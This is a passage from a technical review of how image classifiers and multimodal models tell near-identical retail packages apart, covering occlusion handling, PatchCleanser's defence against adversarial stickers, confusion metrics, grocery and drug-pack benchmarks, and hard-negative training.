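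CutMix can produce labels that are wrong even on average, because it sets them by area, and cartons A and B differ only in the strip. Suppose two pictures of the cartons are well aligned and $\lambda$ is 0.75. If the box falls on the strip, the picture shows carton B in every detail, but its label is 75% A. If it falls on the photograph of the soup bowl, which both cartons share, the label becomes 25% B although the picture hasn't changed. *MixPro* (2023) describes a method for transformers that uses the network's own attention, a measure of how much weight it gives each region, to help set the mixed labels. DeiT-S trained this way did better than ordinary DeiT-S at every level of patch removal. For the cartons, though, the method would help only once the network had learned to give the strip a lot of weight.

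Many developers already use these methods without choosing to. Roboflow notes that the training software for YOLO26, a recent object detector, applies random erasing and several kinds of image mixing by default. A shop that trains on near-identical packages should check those settings before adding more erasing or mixing.

### Deciding between object and occluder

Kortylewski and colleagues also changed the network itself, so that it can treat part of a photograph as something other than the object. Their CompositionalNet uses the grid of features from a late layer of VGG-16. Each position $p$ in the grid has a list of numbers $f_p$ describing that area of the photograph.

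1. Software sorts the feature lists from the training pictures into clusters. A cluster often corresponds to a recognisable part, such as a tyre.
2. For each class, seen from each of four typical viewpoints, training estimates how likely each cluster is at each position. A car seen from the side has tyres near the bottom, for example.
3. From random pictures without any of the objects, the software estimates how likely each cluster is anywhere at all. This is the occluder model. (There are five, and the network uses whichever fits best.)
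4. At each position in a new picture, the network compares how well the class and the occluder model explain the features, and keeps the better explanation.
5. The network combines the results over all positions and returns the class with the highest total.

For a class $y$ seen from one viewpoint, this amounts to the likelihood

$$p(F \mid y) = \prod_p \max\Big\{(1-\pi)\sum_k \alpha_{p,k,y}\, p(f_p \mid k),\;\; \pi\, p(f_p \mid \text{occluder})\Big\}$$

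Here $F$ is the whole grid, $\alpha_{p,k,y}$ is the expected share of cluster $k$ at position $p$, and $\pi$ is a fixed prior probability that something covers a position. The term $p(f_p \mid k)$ grows with the cosine similarity between the features and the cluster's centre.

Suppose the grid has only four positions, and a hand covers the last. The four sets of features have likelihoods of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.001 under the soup carton, and 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 under a bleach bottle. The 0.3 is high because the hand happens to resemble the curve of the bottle. The products are 0.000336 for the carton and 0.0006 for the bottle, so the bottle wins because of the hand. An occluder model with a likelihood of 0.05 everywhere corrects this. (All these numbers already include $\pi$.) It replaces only the carton's 0.001, which raises the carton's total to 0.0168, 28 times the bottle's unchanged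 0.0006.

Kortylewski and colleagues trained VGG-16 and CompositionalNet on clear pictures of vehicles, then tested them on pictures with cut-out objects pasted over 60–80% of each vehicle. VGG-16 scored 62.2% and CompositionalNet 88.4%. When real objects hid the same share of the vehicle, CompositionalNet scored 86.3% without covered training pictures and 90.4% with CutPaste. This test had only 73 vehicles, and CompositionalNet recognised four more of them than VGG-16 trained with CutPaste, or seven more when both used CutPaste. The test with 20–40% hidden is better evidence of an advantage because it used 768 pictures. CompositionalNet scored 95.3% on it without covered training pictures, and VGG-16 scored 92.3% with CutPaste.

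The results varied with the choice of layer, which fits the mixing of features. A version built on a deeper layer scored 90.1% when large white boxes covered the objects and 72.8% when cut-out objects covered them, while one built on a shallower layer scored 86.3% and 88.1% respectively. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that occluders with a fine, irregular outline disturb the deeper features more, and their final model combines both layers. A longer paper with the same main title, *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), reports that the method also improves ResNet-50 and ResNeXt under occlusion.

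These results are hard to reconcile with those from IRUO, where CompositionalNet came last. The difference may arise partly because the model relies on each part being in a fixed place for each of a few viewpoints. This suits cars better than cats, which can curl up. It should suit packages even better, because they are rigid and carry the same print in the same place, but none of these experiments used packages.

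The occluder model makes look-alikes harder to tell apart, because it limits how much any one position can count against a class. Suppose an image shows carton B, and the features of its flavour strip have a likelihood of 0.6 under B and 0.001 under the similar carton A. Without an occluder model, the strip favours B by 600 to 1. With one, the network can treat the basil on B's label as an obstruction in front of carton A, which raises the likelihood for A to 0.05 and reduces B's advantage to 12 to 1. Any glare elsewhere that favours A by more than that will produce the wrong answer. When a hand covers the strip, the two cartons correctly tie.

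Adding products is also laborious for a shop. Each new product needs its own estimates for every position and viewpoint, and someone has to supply the photographs for them, whereas catalogue matching needs only one more embedding.

### Giving covered patches less weight

Transformers have a way to discount covered areas without a separate model of the occluder. They repeatedly update the description of each patch of the picture with a weighted average of the others:

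$$\text{new}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The vector $v_j$ holds the content of patch $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is the network's score for how relevant patch $j$ is to patch $i$. If three visible patches score 2 and a blacked-out patch scores −2, it gets a weight of 0.6%, whereas a plain average would give it 25%. A convolutional layer, by contrast, applies the same filter weights whatever the content.

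Naseer and colleagues tested how well image classifiers cope with missing parts. They divided each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some at random. With half the squares gone, DeiT-S still classified 70% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50. With 90% gone, the larger DeiT-B classified 37% correctly. Its attention maps showed that the early layers attended to all areas, while the later ones concentrated on the squares that were left. They also measured the correlation between a picture's final features with half the squares removed and with none removed, which was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50.

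These figures are from 2021, but Roboflow's 2026 guide still cites them as evidence that transformers are naturally robust to occlusion. The difference would probably be far smaller in a shop, for several reasons.

Scattered black squares create hundreds of sharp edges of a kind absent from convolutional networks' training images, whereas a hand or a price ticket creates few. In IRUO, which uses real occluders, ResNet-50 trailed DeiT-B by about 14 points at the severe level, with nothing like the collapse to 0.1% seen with black squares. IRUO is also an easier test, with fewer classes.

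Alignment matters too, since the removed squares coincided exactly with the patches of most of the transformers. Naseer and colleagues checked this by shifting the squares, changing their size and deleting single pixels. The transformers kept their advantage, although the largest model, ViT-L, did noticeably worse once the squares no longer lined up. But when they removed a few large blocks, which resemble a hand over a package much more than many small squares do, the gap between transformers and convolutional networks narrowed.

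The networks also differed in their training. The DeiT models had extensive augmentation, and the published DeiT recipe includes random erasing and CutMix, so they were trained on partly covered images. This cannot explain everything, because ViT-L lacked that augmentation and its features still had a correlation of 0.81 when half the patches were missing. However, ViT-L also had more than ten times as many parameters as ResNet-50. ResNet-50's age may also account for some of the gap, as King and colleagues' results suggest.

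A black square is easy to discount because it is blank, but a neighbouring package carries the kind of print that a product recogniser has learned to treat as relevant. The mechanism that lets a transformer give an occluder less weight can also give it more, much as attention shifted to the occluders in Gijzen and colleagues' tests.

### Stickers made to fool a classifier

An attacker may also design an occluder to mislead the classifier. In an adversarial patch attack, they compute a pattern that pushes the classifier towards a wrong answer, print it and stick it on the object. For instance, a shopper might do this to make an expensive bottle register as a cheap one. The sticker can be small and need not cover anything important, because the pattern itself misleads the classifier. In one test in *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), such patches reduced an undefended transformer's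 accuracy on ImageNet to 1.7%, and a stronger attack reduced it to zero.

Early defences looked for signs of tampering, and attackers who knew how they worked could get round them. PatchCleanser is a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It assumes one square patch, no larger than a stated size, but the attacker may put it anywhere, print anything on it and know every detail of the defence. PatchCleanser aims to cover the patch with a blank mask and classify the rest of the picture. Because the patch's location is unknown, the software tries masks all over the picture and then has to work out which answer to trust.

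The masks must form a covering set, meaning that wherever the patch is, at least one mask hides all of it. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the software moves the mask $s$ pixels at a time, the mask must be at least

$$m = p + s - 1$$

pixels wide, or a patch could straddle two masks without either hiding it completely. Larger steps mean fewer masks to try but bigger ones. Xiang and colleagues normally used 36 masks. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of a standard picture, that requires masks of 64 by 64, which are four times as large as the patch.

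Suppose a picture of a soup carton is divided into 4 by 4 cells, and a sticker covers one cell in the top right quarter. If the masks move in steps of two cells, they must be 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 cells wide, so four masks, one for each quarter of the picture, form a covering set. The undefended network labels the picture "bleach".

In the first round, the software applies each mask separately and collects four answers. If they all agree, it returns that answer and stops. Otherwise it notes the most common answer and checks each minority answer in turn. It keeps the mask that produced the minority answer and adds each mask in the set, one at a time, as a second mask. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, the software returns it. If any differs, it goes on to the next minority answer. If no minority answer passes this check, it returns the most common answer from the first round.

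| | Top left masked | Top right masked | Bottom left masked | Bottom right masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | bleach | soup | beans | bleach |
| Second round, keeping bottom left | beans | soup | beans | beans |
| Second round, keeping top right | soup | soup | soup | soup |

"Bleach" is the most common answer in the first round, so the software checks the less common answers, "beans" and "soup". The bottom left mask gave "beans", but adding the top right mask hides the sticker and changes the answer to "soup", so the software discards "beans". The top right mask gave "soup" because it already hides the sticker. Adding a second mask never changes that answer, so the software returns "soup".

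The guarantee rests on a condition that Xiang and colleagues call two-mask correctness. If $x$ is the photograph without a sticker, $y$ the right answer and $F$ the network, then

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1$$

The pairs include each mask paired with itself, which has the same effect as applying that mask once. If the condition holds and the masks form a covering set, no sticker of the stated size can produce a wrong answer.

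1. Some mask in the first round hides the whole sticker. The result is identical to the clean photograph under that mask, so the answer is right. The four answers in the example can therefore never agree on a wrong one.
2. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second round. Whichever mask the software has kept, one of the second masks hides the sticker, and the answer is then right, which breaks the agreement.
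3. If the most common answer is wrong, the right answer is in the minority. When the software tries the mask that hid the sticker, every second mask gives the right answer, so the software returns it and never falls back on the most common one.

Xiang and colleagues measured the protection as the share of test photographs that meet the condition, which they call certified robust accuracy. With a vision transformer and patches covering 2% of the picture, it was 62.1% on ImageNet, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below that of the undefended network. With only ten easily distinguished classes, certified robust accuracy rose to 96.4%. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the best defence of its kind for pictures with one label.

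Training on partly covered pictures, as Cutout does, matters a great deal because certification tests whether a model can recognise such pictures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Cutout training raised ResNet's certified accuracy from 39.4% to 78.8%.

The figure applies to a test set and cannot certify a particular photograph at a till, because checking the condition requires knowing the right answer in advance. It also depends on the assumed number and shape of the stickers. On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, the certified accuracy was 63.2% against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, but 45.8% against two patches of 1% each. Allowing a single 1% patch to be any rectangle, including a long thin one, lowered it from 68.2% to 49.8%. The defence is also slow, taking 672 milliseconds per picture in its most accurate setting, compared with about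 17 for the plain transformer. *PatchCURE* (2023) describes a variant that can apply the masks to the network's intermediate features instead of the picture, to help reduce this time.

### Why look-alikes break the guarantee

PatchCleanser assumes that a picture with two masks on it still shows what it is a picture of. For cartons A and B, that fails as soon as a mask can cover the flavour strip. Call the two photographs $x_A$ and $x_B$, and suppose they are identical apart from the strip. Under a mask $m$ that hides it,

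$$x_A \odot m = x_B \odot m$$

If masks hide everything that distinguishes product A from product B, the network receives the same picture for both and must return the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Two-mask correctness, which requires the right answer under every pair of masks, can therefore hold for A or B but not both. However well the network is trained, its certified accuracy on equal numbers of each product cannot exceed 50% for such a pair, or 10% for a family of ten flavours that look the same when masked.

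The defence can lower accuracy even when there is no sticker. In the grid example, suppose the strip lies in the bottom right quarter and the network returns "carton B" when it can't use the strip. A customer presents carton A. The three masks that leave the strip visible give "carton A", but the bottom right mask gives "carton B". The software checks this minority answer by keeping the bottom right mask and adding each of the others in turn. The strip stays hidden, so all four answers are "carton B", and the software returns it, whereas the undefended network would have been right. Carton B is still recognised correctly, so accuracy on the pair falls from 100% to 50%. The defence caused hardly any such loss on ImageNet, because most of its classes differ in many places.

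Certification can fail even when no sticker of the stated size could hide the strip. A 32-pixel patch cannot cover all of a strip 60 pixels wide, but a 64-pixel mask can. The failed check then shows only that PatchCleanser offers no guarantee, and another defence might still provide one. If the sticker can cover the whole strip, no method that works from the photograph alone can help, because the attacker can make the two photographs identical by pasting a copy of B's strip onto carton A, without computing a pattern.

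Two of Xiang and colleagues' results look like milder forms of this problem. With the same transformer and patch size, certified accuracy was 89.1% on CIFAR-10 but 71.7% on photographs of house numbers, although both datasets have ten classes and accuracy without an attack was nearly the same. One possible reason is that a mask over the left side of an 8 leaves something close to a 3. Across ImageNet classes, certified accuracy ranged from 100% for hamsters to 4% for Appenzellers (a Swiss mountain dog) and for screens. Xiang and colleagues leave the reasons to future work, but close resemblance between classes is a likely one, because ImageNet also includes other Swiss mountain dogs and a separate class for monitors.

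The guarantee can still hold if the network only has to identify the maker's soup, not its flavour. A and B then count as the same answer, so hiding the strip no longer matters. A shop could use PatchCleanser to prevent a sticker from making the network mistake a bottle of whisky for a bag of onions, and rely on another check, such as the barcode, to identify a soup's flavour.

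## Look-alike packages and how confusion is measured

A look-alike is a different product whose package is hard to tell apart from the one being identified. The distinguishing detail is the part that differs between the two packages, which for soup cartons A and B is the flavour strip. A classifier can confuse the cartons even when the whole strip is visible, because the rest of the image fits both products equally well.

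### How look-alikes arise

Many look-alikes belong to the same product line. The maker gives the line a common design so that shoppers recognise the brand, and changes only a few words or a band of colour for each flavour or strength. Sizes can be harder to tell apart than flavours, because a small bottle and a large one may carry the same print. Peng and colleagues point out that a product's size in a picture does not show its real size. A photograph of a whole shelf at least lets one compare a package with its neighbours, but the usual system cuts out each package separately. Multipacks add another difficulty. *WeMM-Ecom* (2026), which describes a model for WeChat's online shops, gives the example of a single 500 g bag and a pack of two 250 g bags, which may contain the same amount of the same product but are separate SKUs.

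A rival may also imitate a package on purpose. A supermarket might sell its own tomato soup in a carton with the same colours and steaming bowl as carton A, but with the supermarket's name on the front. Brand owners sometimes go to court over such packaging, but the carton is not a counterfeit, because the supermarket does not claim that A's maker produced the soup. The brand name distinguishes the two cartons and is often among the largest print on the package, so a classifier has more visual evidence to use than it does with two flavours.

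Some resemblances are accidental. Many medicines are small white tablets in foil, whoever makes them.

A redesign creates the opposite problem. The winter and spring cartons of A may look different, but they are the same product with the same barcode, and a till should treat them alike. You, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *PURE*, a product-matching test from Alibaba, by telling models to ignore differences in packaging presentation when judging whether two listings show the same item.

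| Pair of packages | Similar in appearance? | Same product? | Counterfeit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two flavours from one maker | Yes | No | No |
| A known brand and a rival's imitation | Yes | No | No |
| Old and new designs of one soup | Perhaps not | Yes | No |
| A genuine carton and a fake under the same name | Yes | No, though the fake claims to be | Yes, the fake |

A single similarity threshold cannot both tell flavours apart and accept redesigns. If cartons of two flavours, A and B, have a cosine similarity of 0.99, and the old and new cartons of A have one of 0.90, any threshold low enough to accept the new design also accepts the wrong flavour. A shop can avoid this by storing a catalogue image of each design under the same product number, but it still has to distinguish A from B.

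### What overall accuracy hides

A classifier can have high overall accuracy even if it cannot tell look-alike packages apart. In a shop with 1,000 products that appear equally often in the test photographs, a classifier might recognise 960 every time but choose at random within each of 20 pairs of look-alike flavours. Its overall accuracy would be 98%, but its accuracy on the 40 look-alikes would be 50%.

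RP2K, the shelf collection by Peng and colleagues, contains many such products. They drew a map of the collection on which similar pictures lie close together. Packages of different shapes mostly formed separate groups, but when they coloured in seven tobacco products, those were mixed up with one another. (They had shrunk the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels for this, which would have erased most of the small print.)

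Of the two standard networks tested, ResNet-34 was slightly more accurate overall than InceptionV3 (95.18% against 94.69%), but InceptionV3 was more accurate on liquors, the category with the lowest accuracy. It scored 79.57% on liquors against 76.99% for ResNet-34, a difference of about 50 photos out of 1,939. A shop that sells mainly spirits would therefore have picked the less accurate network for its products if it had chosen by overall accuracy.

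RP2K's labels let a tester pick out products that differ only in flavour or only in size and score them separately. *Retail-YU* (Baz, 2025) provides a newer collection of 1,505 SKUs, with a set of shelf photographs and a set of web pictures, one per SKU.

### Measures that expose confusion

The most direct measure tests each product only against its nearest look-alike:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{\text{photos matched more closely to the right product than to its look-alike}}{\text{all photos of products in the pairs}}$$

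Guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs, so 60% is poor, although it would be impressive for a choice among 1,000 products. If the pairs are drawn from each model's own embeddings, every model is tested on different pairs, so a comparison needs one fixed list. Marsili, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Same or Not?*, made such a list for household objects by using CLIP to shortlist similar pictures, from which people chose the final pairs. Pairs like these also serve as hard negatives in training.

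In a family of six flavours, a confusion table shows whether most of the wrong answers name the same flavour, which pair accuracy doesn't show. Ting, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *A drug identification model developed using deep learning technologies*, explain the table with an invented example of 28 packs of three drugs. Each row is the true drug and each column is the classifier's answer.

| | Answer: drug A | Answer: drug B | Answer: drug C |
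|---|---|---|---|
| Really drug A | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Really drug B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Really drug C | 0 | 1 | 12 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 21 out of 28, so the overall accuracy is 75%. Five of the seven mistakes are between A and B. Accuracy is 92% for drug C but 50% for drug B. For a shop with thousands of products, the full table would be too large to read, but a small table for each product line, with an extra column for answers outside that line, shows whether the mistakes stay within it.

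The score also depends on which products the catalogue treats as separate. If A and B counted as one drug, 26 of the 28 answers would be right, raising accuracy to 93% with no change to the classifier. The web-scraped catalogue in *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) had separate entries for "cheddar", "mature cheddar" and "orkney extra mature cheddar", which are difficult to tell apart in web images. Merging such entries raises the score, and the paper, as its title indicates, attributes the gain to scoring rather than better learning. The merged score would be the wrong one to quote for a till that charges different prices for the three cheeses.

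The gap between Recall@1 and Recall@5 is easier to measure because it needs no list of look-alikes. A large gap suggests that the system finds the right group of similar products but picks the wrong one within it. In RP2K, ResNet-34's gap was 19.5 points on liquors (76.99% against 96.44%) and 5.8 points on cosmetics (87.87% against 93.71%). Peng and colleagues attribute the low accuracy in both categories to similar packages and too few training images. The shortage of images is a more likely explanation for cosmetics, which had only 33 per SKU. Similar packaging probably matters more for liquors, which were recognised least often despite having 112 images per SKU, more than tobacco or soft drinks.

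However, the gap can understate the confusion. If a soup comes in twelve flavours, the right one may rank below fifth even though every result above it is another flavour of the same soup. The gap also doesn't show which products ranked first, and a tester can learn that only from the confusion table.

### A test of 190 models on groceries

The gap is the main finding of the grocery study by Maminta and Atienza. They tested all 190 models that were usable as of September 2025 in OpenCLIP, a public collection of vision-language models. None received further training on groceries. The photographs came from the GroceryVision Challenge, a competition in which, according to GroceryVision's *Dataset Challenges*, entrants rank catalogue products by the similarity between images and descriptions. Maminta and Atienza kept 12,944 front-facing views of 409 SKUs, with one description for each SKU. Each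 model ranked all 409 descriptions by cosine similarity to each photo.

The best model was a 1.87-billion-parameter version of Google's SigLIP2. The table groups the photos by the correct product's rank.

| Model | First | Second to fifth | Lower than fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L-14 | 56.8% | 24.6% | 18.6% |
| MobileCLIP-B | 65.3% | 20.7% | 14.0% |
| PE-Core-L-14 | 75.8% | 17.9% | 6.3% |
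| SigLIP2 (best) | 77.0% | 17.5% | 5.5% |

Maminta and Atienza write that the best model fails to rank the right product first in 17.5% of cases, but the table shows that it fails in 23%. The 17.5% covers only the cases where the right product was in the top five but not first. In most of those cases it came second or third, since Recall@3 was 0.923 and Recall@5 was 0.945.

From CLIP to the best SigLIP2 model, the share of photos for which the right product ranked below fifth fell by 70%, while the share for which it ranked second to fifth fell by only 29%. These near misses therefore rose from 57% to 76% of all errors. Progress in general-purpose models seems to have helped comparatively little with telling look-alikes apart.

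The catalogue was also small. *UMRetail*, a collection of crowded shelf photographs, by contrast has 3,812 classes, and CLIP's top-1 accuracy on them was 2.39%. A Chinese-language version of CLIP reached 13.43%.

Maminta and Atienza conclude that training data quality matters more than model size. In their clearest comparison, ViT-B-16, a network with 150 million parameters, had a Recall@1 of 0.443 when trained on WIT-400M, the web data behind the original CLIP. It reached 0.608 when trained on DataComp-XL, a collection filtered to remove pictures with ill-fitting text. The original ViT-L-14, which is nearly three times as large, scored only 0.568.

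The gain can't be attributed entirely to filtering, because the two collections also differ in size. The same small network scored 0.535 after training on LAION-2B, which is much larger than WIT-400M but noisy. DataComp-XL's advantage over LAION-2B was 7.3 points for this network, 7.4 for ViT-L-14 and 4.0 for the smaller ViT-B-32. These differences are probably better estimates of what filtering contributes, though the training runs may have differed in other ways.

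They also recommend a practical limit of 384 pixels on the width of input images. One SigLIP2 model scored 0.701 at 384 pixels and 0.700 at 512, although the larger input took 1.7 times as much computation. But it was the only model they tested above 384 pixels. They suspect that at high resolution the networks respond to camera noise and compression artefacts. Two other models, ViTamin-XL and CLIP, lost accuracy at higher resolutions within the 384-pixel limit, while the best model improved slightly, from 0.763 at 256 pixels to 0.770 at 384. Higher resolution helps with small print only if the photograph is sharp enough to show it and the description mentions its content.

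### Could the descriptions be at fault?

CLIP's text network accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many of the catalogue's descriptions were longer, so Maminta and Atienza used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to shorten them. They told it to put visible attributes first, and listed colour, shape, brand, size, packaging and form, but not flavour.

They then checked the length of 250 of the 409 descriptions and whether each kept the colour, shape, brand and size. All 250 passed. The check did not cover flavour, so a description of a red soup can with the right brand and size would have passed even without the words "corn chowder". If the shortened descriptions of two soups both leave out the flavour, no model can reliably rank the right one first, however well it recognises the label. Even when the flavour is kept, a description that begins with the can's colour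 and shape gives more space to what the soups have in common.

Every model used the same descriptions, and the best one got 77.0% right, so the descriptions can account for at most 23 points of lost accuracy, which is enough to cover the entire gap. Shortening the descriptions may still have been better than letting the text network cut off everything after the 77th token.

A large gap can also arise without written descriptions. In the test by Peng and colleagues, ResNet-34 chose from a fixed list of products, and its gap on liquors was still 19.5 points. *PRISM* (2025), a study of cameras in shopping carts, reports that SigLIP did well when it could return 35 candidates but was less accurate with one. Its example of a difficult pair is canned tomato paste and canned fire-roasted tomatoes. So look-alikes probably cause a substantial gap by themselves, and the shortened descriptions may have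 widened it in the grocery test. Maminta and Atienza tested only the shortened versions. Running a model that accepts longer texts on both versions would show how many points the model loses when descriptions are shortened.

### Blister packs in a Taiwanese hospital

Ting and colleagues measured confusion among medicines in 2020, using methods that are now old. They took 250 drugs in blister packs from the outpatient department of a medical centre in Taiwan. They photographed each side of each pack 72 times, from nine camera angles with the pack turned in eight directions. They trained separate YOLOv2 detectors for the front and the back on three quarters of the photographs and tested them on the rest.

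The front of a blister pack shows the tablets through clear plastic, while the foil on the back carries the drug's name, dose, manufacturer and logo. The model that used images of the front had an F1 score of 93.72%, compared with 95.99% for the model that used images of the back. Measured by recall, the front model missed about 250 of its 4,500 test pictures and the back model missed about 150, or about 40% fewer.

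| Side | True drug | Mistaken for | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front | Ritalin (methylphenidate) | Ambroxol | Same colour and shape of tablet |
| Front | Atenolol | Dihydroergotoxine | Same colour and shape of tablet |
| Back | Ciprofloxacin | Ursodeoxycholic acid | Foil with print of the same colour |
| Back | Alprazolam | Clonazepam | Foil with print of the same colour |

These packs contain different drugs, not different strengths of one drug, and they look alike mostly because their tablets or foil happen to match. The names on the back differ, but the software reduced every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have made the names too small to read. Ting and colleagues suggested that a future model combine images of both sides, which could help when two packs match on only one side.

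The F1 scores don't show how the errors were spread across drugs. Each drug had 18 test pictures per side, so 250 errors could mean that the front model got every drug wrong once or about 14 drugs wrong every time. A pharmacist could tolerate the first case, perhaps by taking another photograph, but in the second a new photograph would give the same wrong answer.

The scores are probably also higher than the models would get in a working pharmacy. The test pictures came from the same photo sessions as the training pictures, and Ting and colleagues chose the best of 100 saved versions of each model by its score. They also say that the model cannot identify packs that someone is holding or has cut.

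### General multimodal models

Large multimodal models, which take both pictures and text as input, can compare two products without any retail training. Marsili and colleagues tested whether such models could tell if two pictures showed the same object. On 1,000 pairs from the ILIAS collection of retail products, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 95.0% of the time, while Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a small open model, scored 54.5%, little better than guessing. On household objects that people had paired because they looked alike, GPT-4o scored 92.2%. Its accuracy on household objects fell to 71.2% when the task was to count how many of three candidates matched a reference picture. Much of that drop is expected, because three independent judgements that are each 92.2% reliable are all correct only 78% of the time.

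Newer models do only slightly better than GPT-4o on the whole test, which also covers birds, plants, art and landmarks. GPT-4o averaged 86.1%. When You and colleagues ran 2026 models on the same questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.2%, Claude Opus 5 88.9% and Qwen3.8-Max 90.0%.

Naming a product without a list of candidates is harder. *FIKA-BENCH* (Li and Peng, 2026) counts an answer as wrong if it names a related product that looks similar to the right one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored highest on products that volunteers had photographed in daily life, at 25.6%. This score is far below what a user would normally see, because Li and Peng removed the questions that strong models could already answer.

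PURE (You et al.) comes closest to a test of near-identical SKUs. It tested ten models on pairs of online listings, each with a picture and text. The models had to decide whether both listings showed the same SKU, with the same colour, size, quantity and capacity. 103 pairs matched and 108 didn't. The table gives the accuracy on each kind of pair and the average of the two, called balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a model that always gives the same answer.

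| Model | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56.3% | 93.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.1% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 63.9% | 60.6% |

With about 100 pairs of each kind, the differences among the first three are too small to mean much. All three rarely mistook different SKUs for the same one, but often failed to recognise two listings of the same SKU. Balanced accuracy alone would not have shown this. You et al. kept only pairs that two earlier systems both got wrong, so the error rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary listings. The products also include items such as shoes, which have no package to read.

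On further questions in PURE, the models seemed to have more trouble seeing differences than understanding them. Claude Opus 5 was right 97.0% of the time when deciding whether two written descriptions of a variant meant the same thing, but only 59.2% of the time when finding a relevant difference between two pictures. Most models answered without extended reasoning, but when it was switched on for Qwen3.8-Max, the model's score at finding differences rose from 47.9% to 70.4%.

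The text of a listing can also mislead a model. In one PURE task, the ten models had to say which rule, if any, made two listings different products. When the products were the same, the models' average accuracy was 48.3% with the titles and 71.7% without them, apparently because they mistook different wording for a different product. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of online shopping tasks, found that models made the opposite error, overestimating how similar two products were because they compared the titles and overlooked small differences in the pictures.

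## Methods for telling look-alikes apart

In a catalogue of thousands of products, almost any two picked at random look different, so a training set of random pairs includes few look-alikes. One remedy is to choose more training pairs that look alike. Other methods are applied after training, such as reading the printed text, enlarging part of the package, or comparing the most likely matches a second time.

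### Learning from near misses

A common way to train a network for catalogue matching uses triplets. Each triplet consists of a photograph from a shop (the query $q$), a catalogue image of the right product (the positive $p$) and a catalogue image of a wrong one (the negative $n$). The network turns all three into embeddings, and training adjusts it to reduce the triplet loss:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; D(q,p) - D(q,n) + \alpha\big)$$

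Here $D$ is the squared distance between two embeddings, and the margin $\alpha$ is how much farther away the wrong product should be than the right one.

Suppose a photo of carton A lies at a squared distance of 0.50 from A's catalogue image, and the margin is 0.20.

| Negative | Squared distance from the photo | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carton B | 0.55 | 0.50 − 0.55 + 0.20 | 0.15 |
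| A bottle of bleach | 1.40 | 0.50 − 1.40 + 0.20 = −0.70 | 0 |

The network ranks A only slightly ahead of B, so the loss is positive and training widens the gap. The bleach gives a loss of zero, which leaves the network unchanged. Once a network can tell soup from bleach, nearly every random negative gives zero, and learning stops long before A and B are safely apart. With 2,000 wrong products to choose from, a random draw has a 1 in 2,000 chance of picking carton B. Hard negatives are wrong products like B that training picks on purpose.

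Training a model to distinguish each product from the nearest "wrong" products is risky if the catalogue contains duplicates. If it lists carton A twice under different numbers, the second listing will be among those "wrong" products, and the model will be trained to separate two pictures of the same product.

### Cat2Real's three stages

Zhang and colleagues built their Walmart system, Cat2Real, around this loss. In every pass through the training data, the software gives each photo one positive and one negative, and how it picks them changes over three stages.

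1. **Same-category negatives.** The positive is the main catalogue image of the right product, a front view. The negative is the main image of another product from the same category, so a soup competes with another soup.
2. **Ranked hard negatives.** The network from the first stage ranks products by their similarity to the right one, and the software draws the negative from the top 50. The positive is now whichever catalogue image of the right product best resembles the photo. The software discards photos that resemble none of them.
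3. **Catalogue views chosen during training.** The software draws the wrong product as before. It then uses the network's latest state to find the closest catalogue image of the right product and the closest one of the wrong product.

In the last two stages, the chance of drawing the product at rank $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{N-i+1}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} j}$$

With $N = 50$, the nearest look-alike has a 3.9% chance of being drawn and the fiftieth a 0.08% chance. The ten nearest account for 36% of the draws, so the network is often trained on close look-alikes but still on a variety of products.

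The choice of view matters because shop photographs don't always show the front. Suppose a photo shows the side of carton A, the positive is A's front, and the negative is B's side. The loss then trains the network to place a side view near a front view and far from another side view, which teaches it little about how the two soups differ. Zhang and colleagues warn that such contradictory triplets can make training unstable. If all three pictures show the side, the remaining difference is between the products.

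### What the hard negatives added

Cat2Real had a top-1 accuracy of 80.73% on 5,043 shelf photos with 2,155 candidate products. The better of two commercial models, Google's Gemini-Embedding-2, reached 68.71%. The benchmark is Walmart's own, and Cat2Real had trained on Walmart's in-store photographs, while the commercial models were general-purpose. The 12-point lead is therefore good evidence that training on retail images helps, but weaker evidence for Cat2Real's particular method.

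Zhang and colleagues' comparisons between versions of their own system say more about the recipe.

| Version | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, the starting network, without retail training | 53.83% | 78.12% |
| After stage 1 | 73.77% | 93.24% |
| After stage 2 | 78.45% | 93.65% |
| After stage 3 (full system) | 80.73% | 94.70% |
| Full system without similar-product negatives | 74.81% | 93.41% |
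| Full system without matching views | 77.42% | 93.52% |
| Full system without discarding poor photos | 79.52% | 94.21% |
| One random negative per photo | 73.78% | 90.15% |
| Four selected negatives per photo | 76.37% | 94.06% |

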